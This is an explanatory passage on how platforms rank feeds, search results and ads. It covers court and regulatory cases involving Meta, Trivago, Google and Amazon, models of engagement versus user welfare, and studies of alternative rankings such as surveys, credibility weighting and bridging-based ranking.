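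Testimony in a third case came closer. California and other states took Meta to trial in Oakland in August 2026, and the company settled for $17 billion within days (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Before the settlement, George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, told jurors that the company had forbidden his team to make safety settings the default for teenagers because it feared they would spend less time on the app. Reducing that time was the project's stated goal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What Meta’s $17-billion settlement revealed about the harms of social media* (2026). His sworn testimony concerned a default setting, and the case ended before a jury could weigh it. He described the same choice that Stepanov recorded in 2020, when a fix for the feed could go ahead only if it didn't reduce engagement much.

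Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, testified that Zuckerberg's preferred measure of harm was "prevalence", the share of content that breaks the company's rules. A video that cuts away just before a body hits the ground breaks no rule, so it doesn't count, however much it distresses viewers. Béjar said the harm his team found was 100 to 400 times what prevalence captured. Meta maintains that it took steps to protect young users, and it agreed to add more safeguards as part of the settlement.

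## 2017 to 2026: court and regulatory findings on rankings that favour paying firms

The cases against Meta revealed the company's aims but not the weights in its feeds. In an Australian case about the hotel website Trivago, however, two computer scientists analysed how the company's ranking worked, and the court quantified customers' losses.

### How Trivago chose its top offer

Trivago compares the prices that booking sites such as Expedia charge for the same hotel. In Australian television adverts, it promised "the ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, its website showed one offer in large green type and put the others in smaller type or behind a button. Booking sites bid the amount they would pay Trivago for each click, whether or not the person booked.

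The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) describes how these bids affected the ranking. Trivago set a minimum bid and hid any offer whose bid fell below it, however cheap the room. It then scored each offer, mainly on the room price and the bid, and gave the top place to the offer with the highest score. Trivago also adjusted each bid by a factor it described as a measure of the booking site's quality, but it called no employee to testify to this.

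The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) alleged that Trivago chose the top offer mainly by the bid. Trivago said price mattered more. Each side's expert quantified the relative importance of bid and price.

| | Room price | Bid per click |
|---|---|---|
| ACCC's expert | 0.7% to 1.0% | 52.9% to 59.2% |
| Trivago's expert | 45.5% to 60.0% | 33.8% to 44.8% |

The ACCC's expert asked why some offers had won and others had not, while Trivago's expert asked which offers would have won if the prices or bids had been different. Trivago's expert compared the market to flats in his neighbourhood, where nobody can let a flat far above the going rent. Because the rents are similar, natural light seems to matter more than rent when people choose a flat.

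An invented formula shows how both could be right. Suppose a website subtracts one point from an offer's score for each dollar of the room price and adds five points for each dollar of the bid. A $200 room with a $1 bid scores −195, a $204 room with a $2 bid scores −194, and a $240 room with a $3 bid scores −225. The $240 room loses because of its price, but the $204 room beats the $200 room because of its higher bid. If most offers are priced within a few dollars of each other, the bid will explain nearly every result.

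The judge, Mark Moshinsky, didn't need to choose between the methods, because the bid was a very significant factor even on the figures from Trivago's expert.

Using data from four cities on three dates, the experts agreed that the top offer was not the cheapest in 66.8% of listings. The top offer was within 1% of the lowest price in 63.1% of all listings, including those where it was the cheapest, and more than 10% above the lowest price in about 11%. When the top offer wasn't the cheapest, it had a higher bid than the cheapest offer 95.9% of the time.

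Trivago's expert argued that high bids might point to better deals. A booking site can afford to pay more per click if more of its visitors book, and they may book because the price includes extras such as breakfast or free cancellation. GoTo's auction of search results relied on similar reasoning. The expert checked 85 listings and found that any statistically significant differences in these extras favoured the top offer. Moshinsky rejected the argument. Nobody knew how the booking sites had set their bids, and the expert hadn't estimated what the extras were worth or included the offers that Trivago hid because the sites had bid too little.

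In January 2020, a Federal Court of Australia judge ruled that Trivago had misled consumers. Trivago appealed and lost that November in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020).

The Federal Court of Australia set the penalty in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022). Between December 2016 and September 2019, about 93% of clicks went to the top offer, and about 57 million clicks went to a top offer that wasn't the cheapest. Trivago earned A$53 million to A$58 million more from those 57 million clicks than it would have if the same people had clicked on the cheapest offer. The two sides estimated that customers paid A$37 million more for their rooms, or about A$30 million after cancellations. The estimate doesn't deduct the value of any extras, because Trivago had no full record of them.

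Despite that gap in the data, this commercial distortion is well documented. Payment counted directly towards the ranking score, raised Trivago's income and made the top position a less reliable guide to the best price. Trivago gained more than its customers lost because booking sites paid for every click, while only about 3% of clicks led to a booking.

Moshinsky set the penalty at A$44.7 million. The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million. The penalty was less than the extra revenue, but Trivago had spent heavily on adverts, and the penalty was over six times the A$6.7 million profit it attributed to Australia for 2017 to 2019. Trivago apologised "unequivocally" to Australian consumers.

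The court also banned Trivago for five years from presenting a top offer as the cheapest or most attractive when it wasn't. The ban covers what Trivago tells people about its ranking but doesn't stop the company from using bids in the score.

### Google Shopping's exemption from demotion

A company can also favour its own service by exempting it from penalties it applies to everyone else. In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google about €2.4 billion for doing this with Google Shopping, its price-comparison service, in 13 countries.

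According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024), Google displayed its own comparison results prominently, in boxes with pictures, while rival comparison sites appeared as plain blue links that Google's algorithms could demote. A Commission fact sheet hosted on the document-sharing site Relayto says that at least two algorithms, one dating from 2004 and the other from 2011, tended to demote rivals. On average, the highest-ranked rival appeared on page four of the search results. Google's own service was not subject to these algorithms.

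Some of these demotions may have been good for users, since a comparison site that mostly copies shops' descriptions is the kind of thin page Panda was meant to demote. The Commission objected to Google's own service being exempt from the algorithms, not to the algorithms themselves. In a statement published in EU Reporter's *Antitrust*, it said Google put its service at or near the top "irrespective of how good or relevant it was". Someone looking for a revenue term in Google's ranking formula could have missed this advantage, because it came from keeping Google Shopping outside the formula.

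In *The European Commission decision on online shopping*, Google replied that it was showing people what they were looking for and that its product results came from "constant innovation, based on user feedback". It attributed some comparison sites' decline to Amazon, where many people now start looking for products.

The EU's General Court upheld the fine in 2021, though it found no proof that Google's conduct had even potentially harmed competition among general search engines. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024. It said that a dominant company doesn't necessarily break competition law by favouring its own products, but that Google's conduct was discriminatory in this case. The rulings establish an abuse of market power, but unlike the Trivago case, they include no estimate of how much more shoppers paid.

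The parties still dispute whether Google's abuse continued after 2017. In June 2026 Google told a tribunal that its changes had ended the abuse, according to Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* reports that a Stockholm court, in a damages case that Klarna Technologies won, had found that the abuse never stopped.

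### The allegation that Amazon accepted irrelevant adverts

In September 2023 the FTC and a group of US states sued Amazon, accusing it of illegally maintaining monopolies. Part of the complaint concerns adverts in Amazon's search results. Fortune (2023) reported the FTC's claim that Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told the company in 2014 "to go big, very big" on advertising. According to the complaint, adverts were all over the top of the site by 2017, and the number shown for one mobile search grew fivefold in a year.

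Amazon's staff called irrelevant adverts "defects". Vice's *Amazon execs intentionally made site shittier to rake in more profit* quotes two examples from the FTC's complaint. A search for a Seattle Seahawks T-shirt returned a Los Angeles Lakers T-shirt, and the first sponsored result in a search for water bottles was buck urine. The FTC alleges that Bezos told executives at a meeting to "accept more defects" because the adverts brought in more revenue than Amazon lost by making shopping worse.

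If this is accurate, Amazon made the trade-off in Hagiu and Jullien's model of steering. It would also be the kind of record missing from the dispute over Google's March 2019 update.

But the FTC is a party to the case and chose which words to quote. An instruction to accept more defects could have meant that Amazon would tolerate some bad adverts while a new business grew, not that it wanted shoppers to see them. In a statement published in GeekWire's *FTC vs Amazon filing reveals more claims about Jeff Bezos alleged role*, Amazon disputed the claim about its leaders, and it has also said that the lawsuit is wrong on the facts and the law. The claims about adverts remain allegations. As of 2025, the court had scheduled the trial for February 2027.

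### Meta's higher prices for suspected fraudsters

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about fraudulent adverts, such as those for fake investments and shops that never deliver. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. If the estimate was lower but fraud was still likely, Meta charged the advertiser more, which the documents termed "penalty bids".

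Meta sells advertising space by auction, and the bid is part of the score that decides which advert appears. Penalising a suspected fraudster makes it harder for them to win, but it can also increase what Meta earns if they win anyway.

Suppose the highest score wins and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. An honest shop bids $10 for a thousand showings of its advert, and a suspected fraudster bids $14. Without a penalty, the fraudster wins and pays $10. If Meta cuts the fraudster's score by 20%, the $14 bid counts as $11.20 and still wins, but the price rises to $12.50, because 80% of $12.50 is $10. Meta earns 25% more from the same fraudulent advert. If the fraudster had bid $12, the penalised bid would have counted as $9.60. The shop would have won and paid $9.60, so Meta would have earned 40 cents less than without the penalty.

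The effect on users therefore depends on how much fraudsters can afford to pay, and those who take the most from each victim can afford the most. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the penalty was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He said tests had led to fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue, which suggests that the penalty often pushed fraudsters out.

The 95% threshold protects honest advertisers from mistaken bans. But if Meta's software is well calibrated, 90 out of 100 advertisers that it rates as 90% likely to be fraudulent are fraudulent, and Meta lets all 100 keep bidding. If the only alternative to a ban were doing nothing, a 95% threshold would make sense only if wrongly banning an honest advertiser were 19 times as bad as letting a fraudster continue (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19).

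Reuters also found that, according to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted questionable advertisers couldn't take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from adverts with clear signs of fraud, according to an estimate in another document from late 2024. That is $3.5 billion every six months, so if nobody else had bought the space, the team could have removed adverts worth only about 4% of that revenue before reaching the limit. In practice, other advertisers would have bought some of the space, so the team could have removed more.

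Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. He said the documents gave "a selective view", and that users' reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% over 18 months. If the team did have to stay within that limit, this is a documented case of revenue restricting a penalty, and a more direct one than Stepanov's 2020 email about Facebook's feed, where the obstacle was a loss of engagement. But the evidence comes from leaked documents, and Meta disputes what they mean.

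### What companies must disclose about rankings

EU Regulation 2019/1150, which has applied since July 2020, requires marketplaces and search engines to disclose the main parameters that determine their rankings and to explain their relative importance. If a business can pay to rank higher, the operator must say so and describe the effect. The operator doesn't have to publish its algorithm or anything that would help people manipulate the results.

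Estimates of how much a ranking factor matters can vary widely with the method used. In the Trivago case, one competent expert put the importance of price at about 1% and another put it at up to 60%. Both methods were valid, so a company could honestly choose the more flattering figure.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing most of the regulation, including the duties on ranking, on the grounds that newer laws had largely replaced it. The repeal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. Companies that show search results would still have to clearly disclose adverts and payments for a higher position, under a separate EU consumer rule in force since 2022.

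The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers recommender systems, which it defines to include feeds and search results on online platforms. Platforms must explain the main parameters in plain language, along with any options users have to change them. Small companies are exempt. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling. They must assess and reduce serious risks that their systems create, including risks to users' well-being. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

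The duty to reduce risks comes closest to regulating the proxy itself, since a company could comply with the disclosure rules by announcing that it ranks everything by engagement. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA, citing its highly personalised recommendations as well as features such as infinite scrolling. TikTok rejected this view, which is not a final decision.

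Courts can also enforce the DSA. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed after they had chosen another one. It ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice of feed. The Commission's first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned X's paid verification badges, advert archive and researchers' access to data, not its ranking.

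### The ban on favouring one's own services

The DMA, under which the Commission also investigated Google's site reputation policy, goes beyond disclosure. It bans "gatekeepers", large companies that the Commission designates, from ranking their own services more favourably than similar services from others. In the Google Shopping case, the Commission had to prove that Google had abused a dominant position. The DMA test is simpler. According to PPC Land, which draws on the full text of the Commission's July 2026 decision against Google, the Commission must show that Google offers a service distinct from its search engine, that other companies offer something similar that appears in the results, and that Google treats its own service more favourably.

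The Commission found that Google had done this with nine services, including its listings of products, flights and hotels, and a solitaire game that appears when someone searches for "play solitaire". It counted every form of prominence as ranking, including pictures and interactive features. It also found that Google treats rivals unequally if it requires them, without justification, to become its business partners to get the same prominence.

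Google objected that the Commission had produced no evidence of harm to users, suppliers or competitors. The Commission replied that the law doesn't require such evidence. Not needing it makes the ban easier to enforce, but also means a breach doesn't prove a commercial distortion. For example, a person who searches for "play solitaire" may be happy to find a game at the top of the page, regardless of who made it.

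The European Commission fined Google €460 million for self-preferencing in search and €430 million for restrictions on app developers, according to its *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026) notes that only Apple and Meta had previously received penalties under the Digital Markets Act. The maximum fine would have been about €35.6 billion. The search fine was about 0.13% of the annual turnover of Google's parent company.

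Google had 60 days to comply, which it could do by giving similar services the same prominence as its own or by removing the extra prominence from its own. The Commission said changes Google was already testing for shopping, hotels and flights were "substantial progress towards compliance". Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, replied that the way the EU was applying the law "continues to break everyday products", according to PPC Land's *Google weighs appeal says 890 million euro EU fine kills search*.

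Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Google had gone to court over two other DMA orders, which require it to open parts of its Android phone software to rival AI assistants and to share search data with competitors. The July decision doesn't cover AI Overviews, the generated summaries Google shows with search results, or AI Mode, its conversational version of search. Google has proposed ways to apply the same principles to both and is still discussing them with the Commission.

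## 2022 to 2026: measuring what engagement ranking costs users, and ranking by other signals

Trivago's customers overpaid in dollars, so the two sides could estimate their loss. The time and attention that users lose to a feed are much harder to quantify, so researchers have instead asked people about the posts in their feeds, or changed the order of the posts to see what happens.

### Why more engagement can mean less welfare

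The model by Kleinberg and colleagues divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, which decides whether to visit. In this model, even a well-meaning platform can keep people for hours they regret. As before, q is the chance after each item that the user would still benefit from more, and p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's "moreishness", is the chance that impulse keeps them there.

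If v is the average value of an item and W is the value of spending the same time elsewhere, a visit has an expected benefit of

(v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

and an expected length, in items, of

1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

Raising either q or p lengthens visits. Raising q also makes users better off, as long as items are worth their time. Raising p makes them worse off unless the more moreish content is better in some other way.

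The table compares two platforms that raise p. Platform A uses the earlier example's numbers, with W = 1, q = 0.9 and every item worth 1.5. On platform B, people also value the moreish items more on reflection, so the average item is worth 1.5 + 0.4p.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Benefit to A's user | Benefit to B's user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 | 4.2 |
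| 0.9 | 19, if the user still came | −4 | −0.4 |

When p rises from 0 to 0.5, visits grow from 10 items to 11 on both platforms, so an A/B test would show the same improvement on each. But users' benefit falls by a fifth on A and rises by a fifth on B. Kleinberg and colleagues add that someone who wrote a browser plugin purely to help users would have the same problem if they could see only behaviour.

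They also prove that if a platform like A keeps raising p to get the longest possible visits, it will end up exactly where the benefit reaches zero. With these numbers, that happens at a p of about 0.83 and 15 items per visit. Platform B reaches that point at a p just below 0.9. After many experiments that all looked successful, either platform would lose its users if it raised p slightly further.

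In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app. This assumption probably makes the apps look better than they are, since many people open them without thinking.

### What Twitter users said about their tweets

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) audited Twitter's feed without the company's help. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The researchers showed people both sets in random order and asked about every tweet, including what emotions its author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. People could take part up to four times.

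Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents, compared with 38%. After reading the tweets the algorithm selected, people also felt worse about their own political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary).

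Users still liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Opponents wrote 16% of the political tweets in the algorithm's feed and 11% in the chronological one, so the algorithm didn't limit users to people who agreed with them.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preference. For each person, they scored roughly 20 tweets, giving a tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more. They kept the ten tweets with the highest scores. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's.

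However, the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by people on the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side didn't. People who can choose what they see may choose not to hear from their opponents.

The researchers found a partial remedy. Many tweets had the same score, and breaking ties in favour of tweets without political hostility satisfied people's preferences just as well, sharply reduced divisive content and removed the echo-chamber effect. A real platform has millions of posts to choose from, so it could probably find more civil posts from the other political side than this small pool held. However, the participants were younger and more Democratic than the public, and the study measured their reactions to single tweets, not the effects of seeing such tweets for months.

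### Why X's feed clashed with its users' values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined why X's feed is misaligned with its users' values. In September and October 2024, they asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about each of 19 values, such as tradition and protecting nature. They collected each person's feeds and had a language model label the values the posts expressed.

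According to Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan con los* (2026), posts from accounts people chose to follow tended to match their values, with a correlation of 0.302 (1 would be a perfect match). Posts the algorithm amplified tended slightly to conflict with those values (−0.150).

The researchers traced the difference to replies. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but often replied to things that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, yet Infobae reports that X gave a reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. The reading of Twitter's code that the NYU centre relayed compared replies with retweets instead. At that maximum of 27, if every other interaction counted the same as a like, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total score (6.8 × 27 ≈ 184, compared with about 93 for the rest).

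The researchers write in *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* (Fast Company Middle East) that the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. They think this is because Democrats object more to the posts they reply to. Epstein also told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that X may have more right-wing content, but that he would need more research to know.

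The study was observational, and the correlation (−0.150) was weak. A questionnaire about values also doesn't measure whether people regretted reading a particular post. Someone who cares about nature, for example, may want to know what an oil lobbyist is saying and may enjoy arguing with him.

Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* notes that X didn't respond formally. But Nikita Bier, by then X's former head of product, posted on 18 August 2026 that the finding was "no longer true". He agreed with the researchers about the cause, writing that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the biggest source of posts designed to anger people, and that X had known that users who replied angrily were shown more of them. In July, X had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, which he said had cut posts designed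 to anger people by an order of magnitude.

This could work without X lowering the weight on strangers' posts. Suppose a stranger's provocation has a 4% chance of a reply and a friend's news has a 1% chance. With a weight of 27, the reply terms are 1.08 for the stranger's post and 0.27 for the friend's. After the change, the friend's term rises to 4.05, and the friend's post ranks above the stranger's. But an angry post by a friend gets the same boost, and Facebook's 2018 formula also favoured close ties without eliminating outrage. Bier's post gave no data, and Engadget's reporter saw no improvement in his own feed.

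### The evidence that engagement ranking keeps users

As described earlier, Cunningham reports that engagement ranking keeps users coming back, which one might not expect if it were simply bad for them. He separates two kinds of high-engagement content. Clickbait, spam and scams attract clicks but repel users over time, while nudity, swearing and partisan speech, which he calls "sensitive" content, attract clicks and keep users coming back. Platforms that asked users directly were often disappointed to find that they felt fairly positive about sensitive content.

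Platforms have a commercial incentive to demote clickbait without outside pressure, because they can expect to gain users in the long run, but they may lose users if they demote partisan anger.

Outside researchers have found a similar effect on use. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, 82% of the people switched to the algorithmic feed kept using X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one reduced engagement only slightly, and this could have been chance.

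Neither turning the algorithm on nor turning it off had a significant effect on people's wellbeing or on how much they disliked the other party. Turning it on did move people's opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, and turning it off didn't move them back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because people started following activists the algorithm showed them and kept following them after it was turned off.

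Retention is better evidence of user welfare than clicks are, but it doesn't measure how much users benefit. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users return whenever a visit does them any good, so a visit with a benefit of 5 and one with a benefit of 0.1 produce the same number of daily users. Bing's sessions-per-user metric has the same weakness. A feed could therefore keep all its users while losing nearly all its value to them. If people open the app out of habit, it could even keep them while making them worse off.

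### Predicting what people would say about a post

One alternative is to put people's stated preferences directly into the score, as YouTube does with its predicted star ratings. The platform asks a small random sample of users whether they were glad to see a post, and a model learns to predict the answer from the post, the user and the user's behaviour.

A platform can also use the survey to learn what each type of engagement says about whether users wanted a post. Suppose people say they wanted 50% of all posts, 80% of the ones they liked and only 35% of the ones they replied to. A model trained on these answers will count a like in a post's favour and a reply against it. X's formula counted both in the post's favour and gave the reply far more weight. Milli and colleagues recommend combining survey answers with engagement data rather than dropping the engagement data, which is far more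 plentiful.

Surveys are harder to game than likes because a creator can't choose who gets the question. Creators can still ask viewers for five stars, or copy whatever features the model has learned to associate with satisfaction. The people who answer may also not be representative of all users. If annoyed users close the survey while contented ones fill it in, the model will overestimate satisfaction. People may also say they want documentaries when they would rather watch football.

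The main drawbacks for the platform are that it annoys users with questions and gives up some engagement. Cunningham calls the results of such experiments mixed.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) proposes asking people about their values once, rather than about individual posts. In a simple version, the user gives each value a weight, and software scores how strongly each post expresses each value. The feed multiplies each score by the user's weight for that value and ranks posts by the total. If someone gives nature a weight of 3 and tradition a weight of 1, a post about restoring a river that scores 0.8 for nature and 0.1 for tradition gets 2.5. A post about a village parade that scores 0 for nature and 0.9 for tradition gets 0.9.

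The researchers say people are good at telling which sample feeds match their values. They have released a browser extension that reorders feeds by users' values, though Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports Epstein's warning that it won't solve every problem and could just echo people's tastes. Sellers could also easily exploit this ranking, for example by writing about saving rivers to sell water bottles. The platform also has to pay for a language model to read every post.

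### Ranking publishers by credibility

A platform can also rank content by someone else's judgement of quality. *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2023) estimated what Reddit, a network of discussion forums, would lose by doing this in its largest forum on US politics.

He needed to know how much a post's position affects how many comments it gets, which is difficult to measure because popular posts rise to the top anyway. Reddit's ranking code was public, so he could recalculate the scores and see what happened when one post narrowly overtook another. Moving from second place to first increased comments by 43.6%. He combined this estimate with a model of which publishers each user likes to comment on, and simulated other rankings.

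A ranking personalised to get the most comments widened the gap between users. People who usually commented on articles from credible publishers kept doing so, while people who preferred less credible publishers got even more of their articles. A ranking that maximised engagement with credible publishers reduced total comments by 5.0%. A compromise between the two rankings reduced comments by 2.0% and raised the credible share of the average user's engagement by 6.8 percentage points, more than half of the possible gain.

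These figures come from a simulation, not a live test on Reddit, in which publishers don't change what they write in response to the new ranking. The loss doesn't contradict Cunningham's claim that adding predictions of quality helps retention. Moehring counted comments, while Cunningham was describing whether people come back months later, so a feed could lose 2% of its comments and still keep more of its users.

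A publisher can't easily raise its own credibility rating, but it can rent it out to other businesses, as newspapers did with their coupon pages. New publishers have no record to rate, however good they are. Whoever assigns the ratings can expect to be accused of political bias, as Meta's fact-checkers were. Moehring uses "quality" to mean what a platform's managers want, which depends partly on advertisers' dislike of appearing next to dubious news. It isn't a measure of user welfare, though people who would rather not be misled would benefit from it.

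### Choosing weights by value, noise and resistance to gaming

Most feeds will keep using a weighted sum of predicted actions, so it would help to choose the weights well. In *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023), Smitha Milli, Emma Pierson and Nikhil Garg judge each action by how reliably it indicates that the user values the post, how accurately it can be predicted, and how easily creators can manipulate it.

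Rare actions are often the most revealing but also the hardest to predict. Suppose users are 10 percentage points more likely to like a post they value than one they don't, and the prediction of a like is typically off by 5 points. They are 15 points more likely to send a valued post to a friend, but that prediction is typically off by 10 points. If the errors are independent, the standard statistical method is to weight each prediction by its gap divided by the square of its error, which gives 0.10 ÷ 0.05² = 40 for the like and 0.15 ÷ 0.10² = 15 for sending. Sending therefore gets less than half the weight of a like, even though it is the stronger sign of value.

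By the same rule, if people reply less often to posts they value than to other posts, the gap is negative and the right weight is also negative. A more accurate prediction would only make the weight more negative.

Creators complicate the choice of weights because they adapt to it. If ending every post with a provocative question doubles their replies, a heavy weight on replies will soon fill the feed with such questions, and replies will no longer indicate what they did when the platform chose the weight. Milli, Pierson and Garg show that users gain when the platform favours actions that reflect value and are easy to predict, while creators as a group gain when it favours actions that reflect value and are hard to fake. When the researchers applied their method to data on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook, the weights that were best for users also reduced misinformation, though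 the researchers hadn't aimed for that.

This was an analysis of past data, not a live test. Running such a formula costs little more than running the old one, but the platform loses whatever engagement the old weights brought in. The platform also still needs surveys or a similar method to learn which actions reflect value, so the formula inherits the problems of that method.

### Rewarding agreement between people who usually disagree

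Bridging-based ranking favours posts that people on both sides of a divide approve of. The largest working example is Community Notes, the system of user-written corrections that X built and Meta copied. It doesn't simply count votes, because the larger side would win every time. It predicts the rating r that user u will give note n as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings and i_u is how generously the user rates. The software places users and notes on the same scale of viewpoints, at f_u and f_n. When a user and a note are on the same side, f_u × f_n is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The remaining term, i_n, is the approval that the note earns regardless of viewpoint. In the basic version of the algorithm, X shows the note only if i_n reaches about 0.40.

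The software uses only the ratings to find the values that best reproduce them. No one labels raters as left or right, so the scale comes from which raters tend to agree with each other. The software also penalizes large values, and it penalizes i_n more heavily than the viewpoints. It therefore attributes as much approval as it can to shared opinions, and only the rest to the note.

In an example with ten users, eight have a viewpoint of +1 and two have −1, and all are equally generous (i_u = 0). "Helpful" counts as 1, "not helpful" counts as 0, and μ is 0.2. All eight users on the larger side rate note A helpful, and both on the smaller side rate it not helpful. To match those ratings, 0.2 + i_n + f_n must equal 1 and 0.2 + i_n − f_n must equal 0, so i_n is 0.30. Six of the eight and both of the others rate note B helpful, so the same sums must equal the two sides' average ratings, 0.75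 and 1, and i_n is about 0.68.

| | Larger side | Smaller side | Overall approval | i_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 80% | 0.30 | No |
| Note B | 6 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 80% | 0.68 | Yes |

(The real software would shrink both values somewhat.)

A feed could use the same idea by multiplying the two sides' approval rates instead of averaging them. Suppose 60% of one side and 5% of the other would like one post, while 35% and 25% would like a second. Averaging ranks the first, more partisan post higher, by 32.5% to 30%, while multiplying ranks the second higher, by 0.0875 to 0.03.

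A group could cheat a bridging system by setting up accounts that vote like its opponents for a few weeks, so that the software places them on the other side, and then having them approve the group's own notes. This takes longer than buying likes, but governments and political campaigns can wait that long. An easier way to game a feed ranked by bridging is to post things both sides like, such as pictures of puppies. Bridging can also fail when nobody cheats, because both sides sometimes agree on something false, and placing users on a single scale can miss disagreements that don't follow the main political divide.

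Waiting for both sides to vote takes time, which helps explain why notes tend to arrive late. A feed that used the same method would lose some of the partisan content that Cunningham says keeps users coming back.

### Field tests of reordered feeds

Browser extensions now let researchers test new rankings on real users without a platform's permission. The best-known case is *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, then moved those posts up or down the feed. People's feelings towards the other party changed within days, according to Beckwith's summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The shift was about two points on a 100-point scale.

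In the larger Prosocial Ranking Challenge, organisers randomly assigned 9,386 desktop social media users to an unchanged feed or one of five alternatives, which ran on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. Some of the alternatives moved bridging posts up, and one of those also moved toxic posts down. Another alternative added news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 points out of 100.

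The title of the organisers' announcement, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, is slightly too optimistic. People spent 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, though they spent 19 seconds more on X. These changes are tiny, but so was the benefit, at 0.03 standard deviations on the main index of polarisation. People also reported more negative experiences on social media. The extension couldn't change what they saw on their phones, so a platform that changed everyone's feed on every device might see larger effects on both polarisation and engagement.

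William Brady and colleagues used Bluesky instead of extensions, because this small rival to X lets outsiders build their own feeds. According to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, they randomly gave 2,000 American partisans one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one gave less weight to politically extreme users. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the engagement feed amplified toxic and emotional political posts, and that the third feed reduced this without spoiling people's experience of the platform.

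Brady concluded that the trade-off between divisive content and engagement "may be overstated", as quoted in MediaCat's *Study*, because participants hadn't become bored and left. But the paper's supplementary information shows that they had to log in twice a day and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so their continued use is weak evidence of how many ordinary users would stay. The surveys of how much participants enjoyed Bluesky, and whether they meant to keep using it, are more useful.

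These experiments haven't shown whether a platform would lose many users by changing its ranking, because each gave new feeds to a few thousand volunteers while everyone else kept posting for the old algorithm. If the whole platform changed, creators would adapt and might write fewer angry posts.

### Would a tax on engagement help?

*Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) proposes a tax to change the platform's incentive. In its model, a platform ranks news items by popularity, giving each click a weight of 1 and each "highlight" (a like or a share) a weight of η. People with extreme views are more likely to highlight items, so a higher η increases engagement but also moves extreme items up and accurate ones down. A platform that profits from engagement therefore chooses a high η. A tax on each highlight makes it choose a lower one.

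Suppose a higher η would bring the platform 20 more clicks and 100 more highlights, each worth one cent. Without a tax, the platform would gain $1.20. A tax of half a cent per highlight would reduce the gain to 70 cents, so the platform would still raise η. Only a tax of more than 1.2 cents per highlight would deter it, and each highlight would then cost the platform more than it earned. A smaller tax would stop only changes that were less profitable before the tax.

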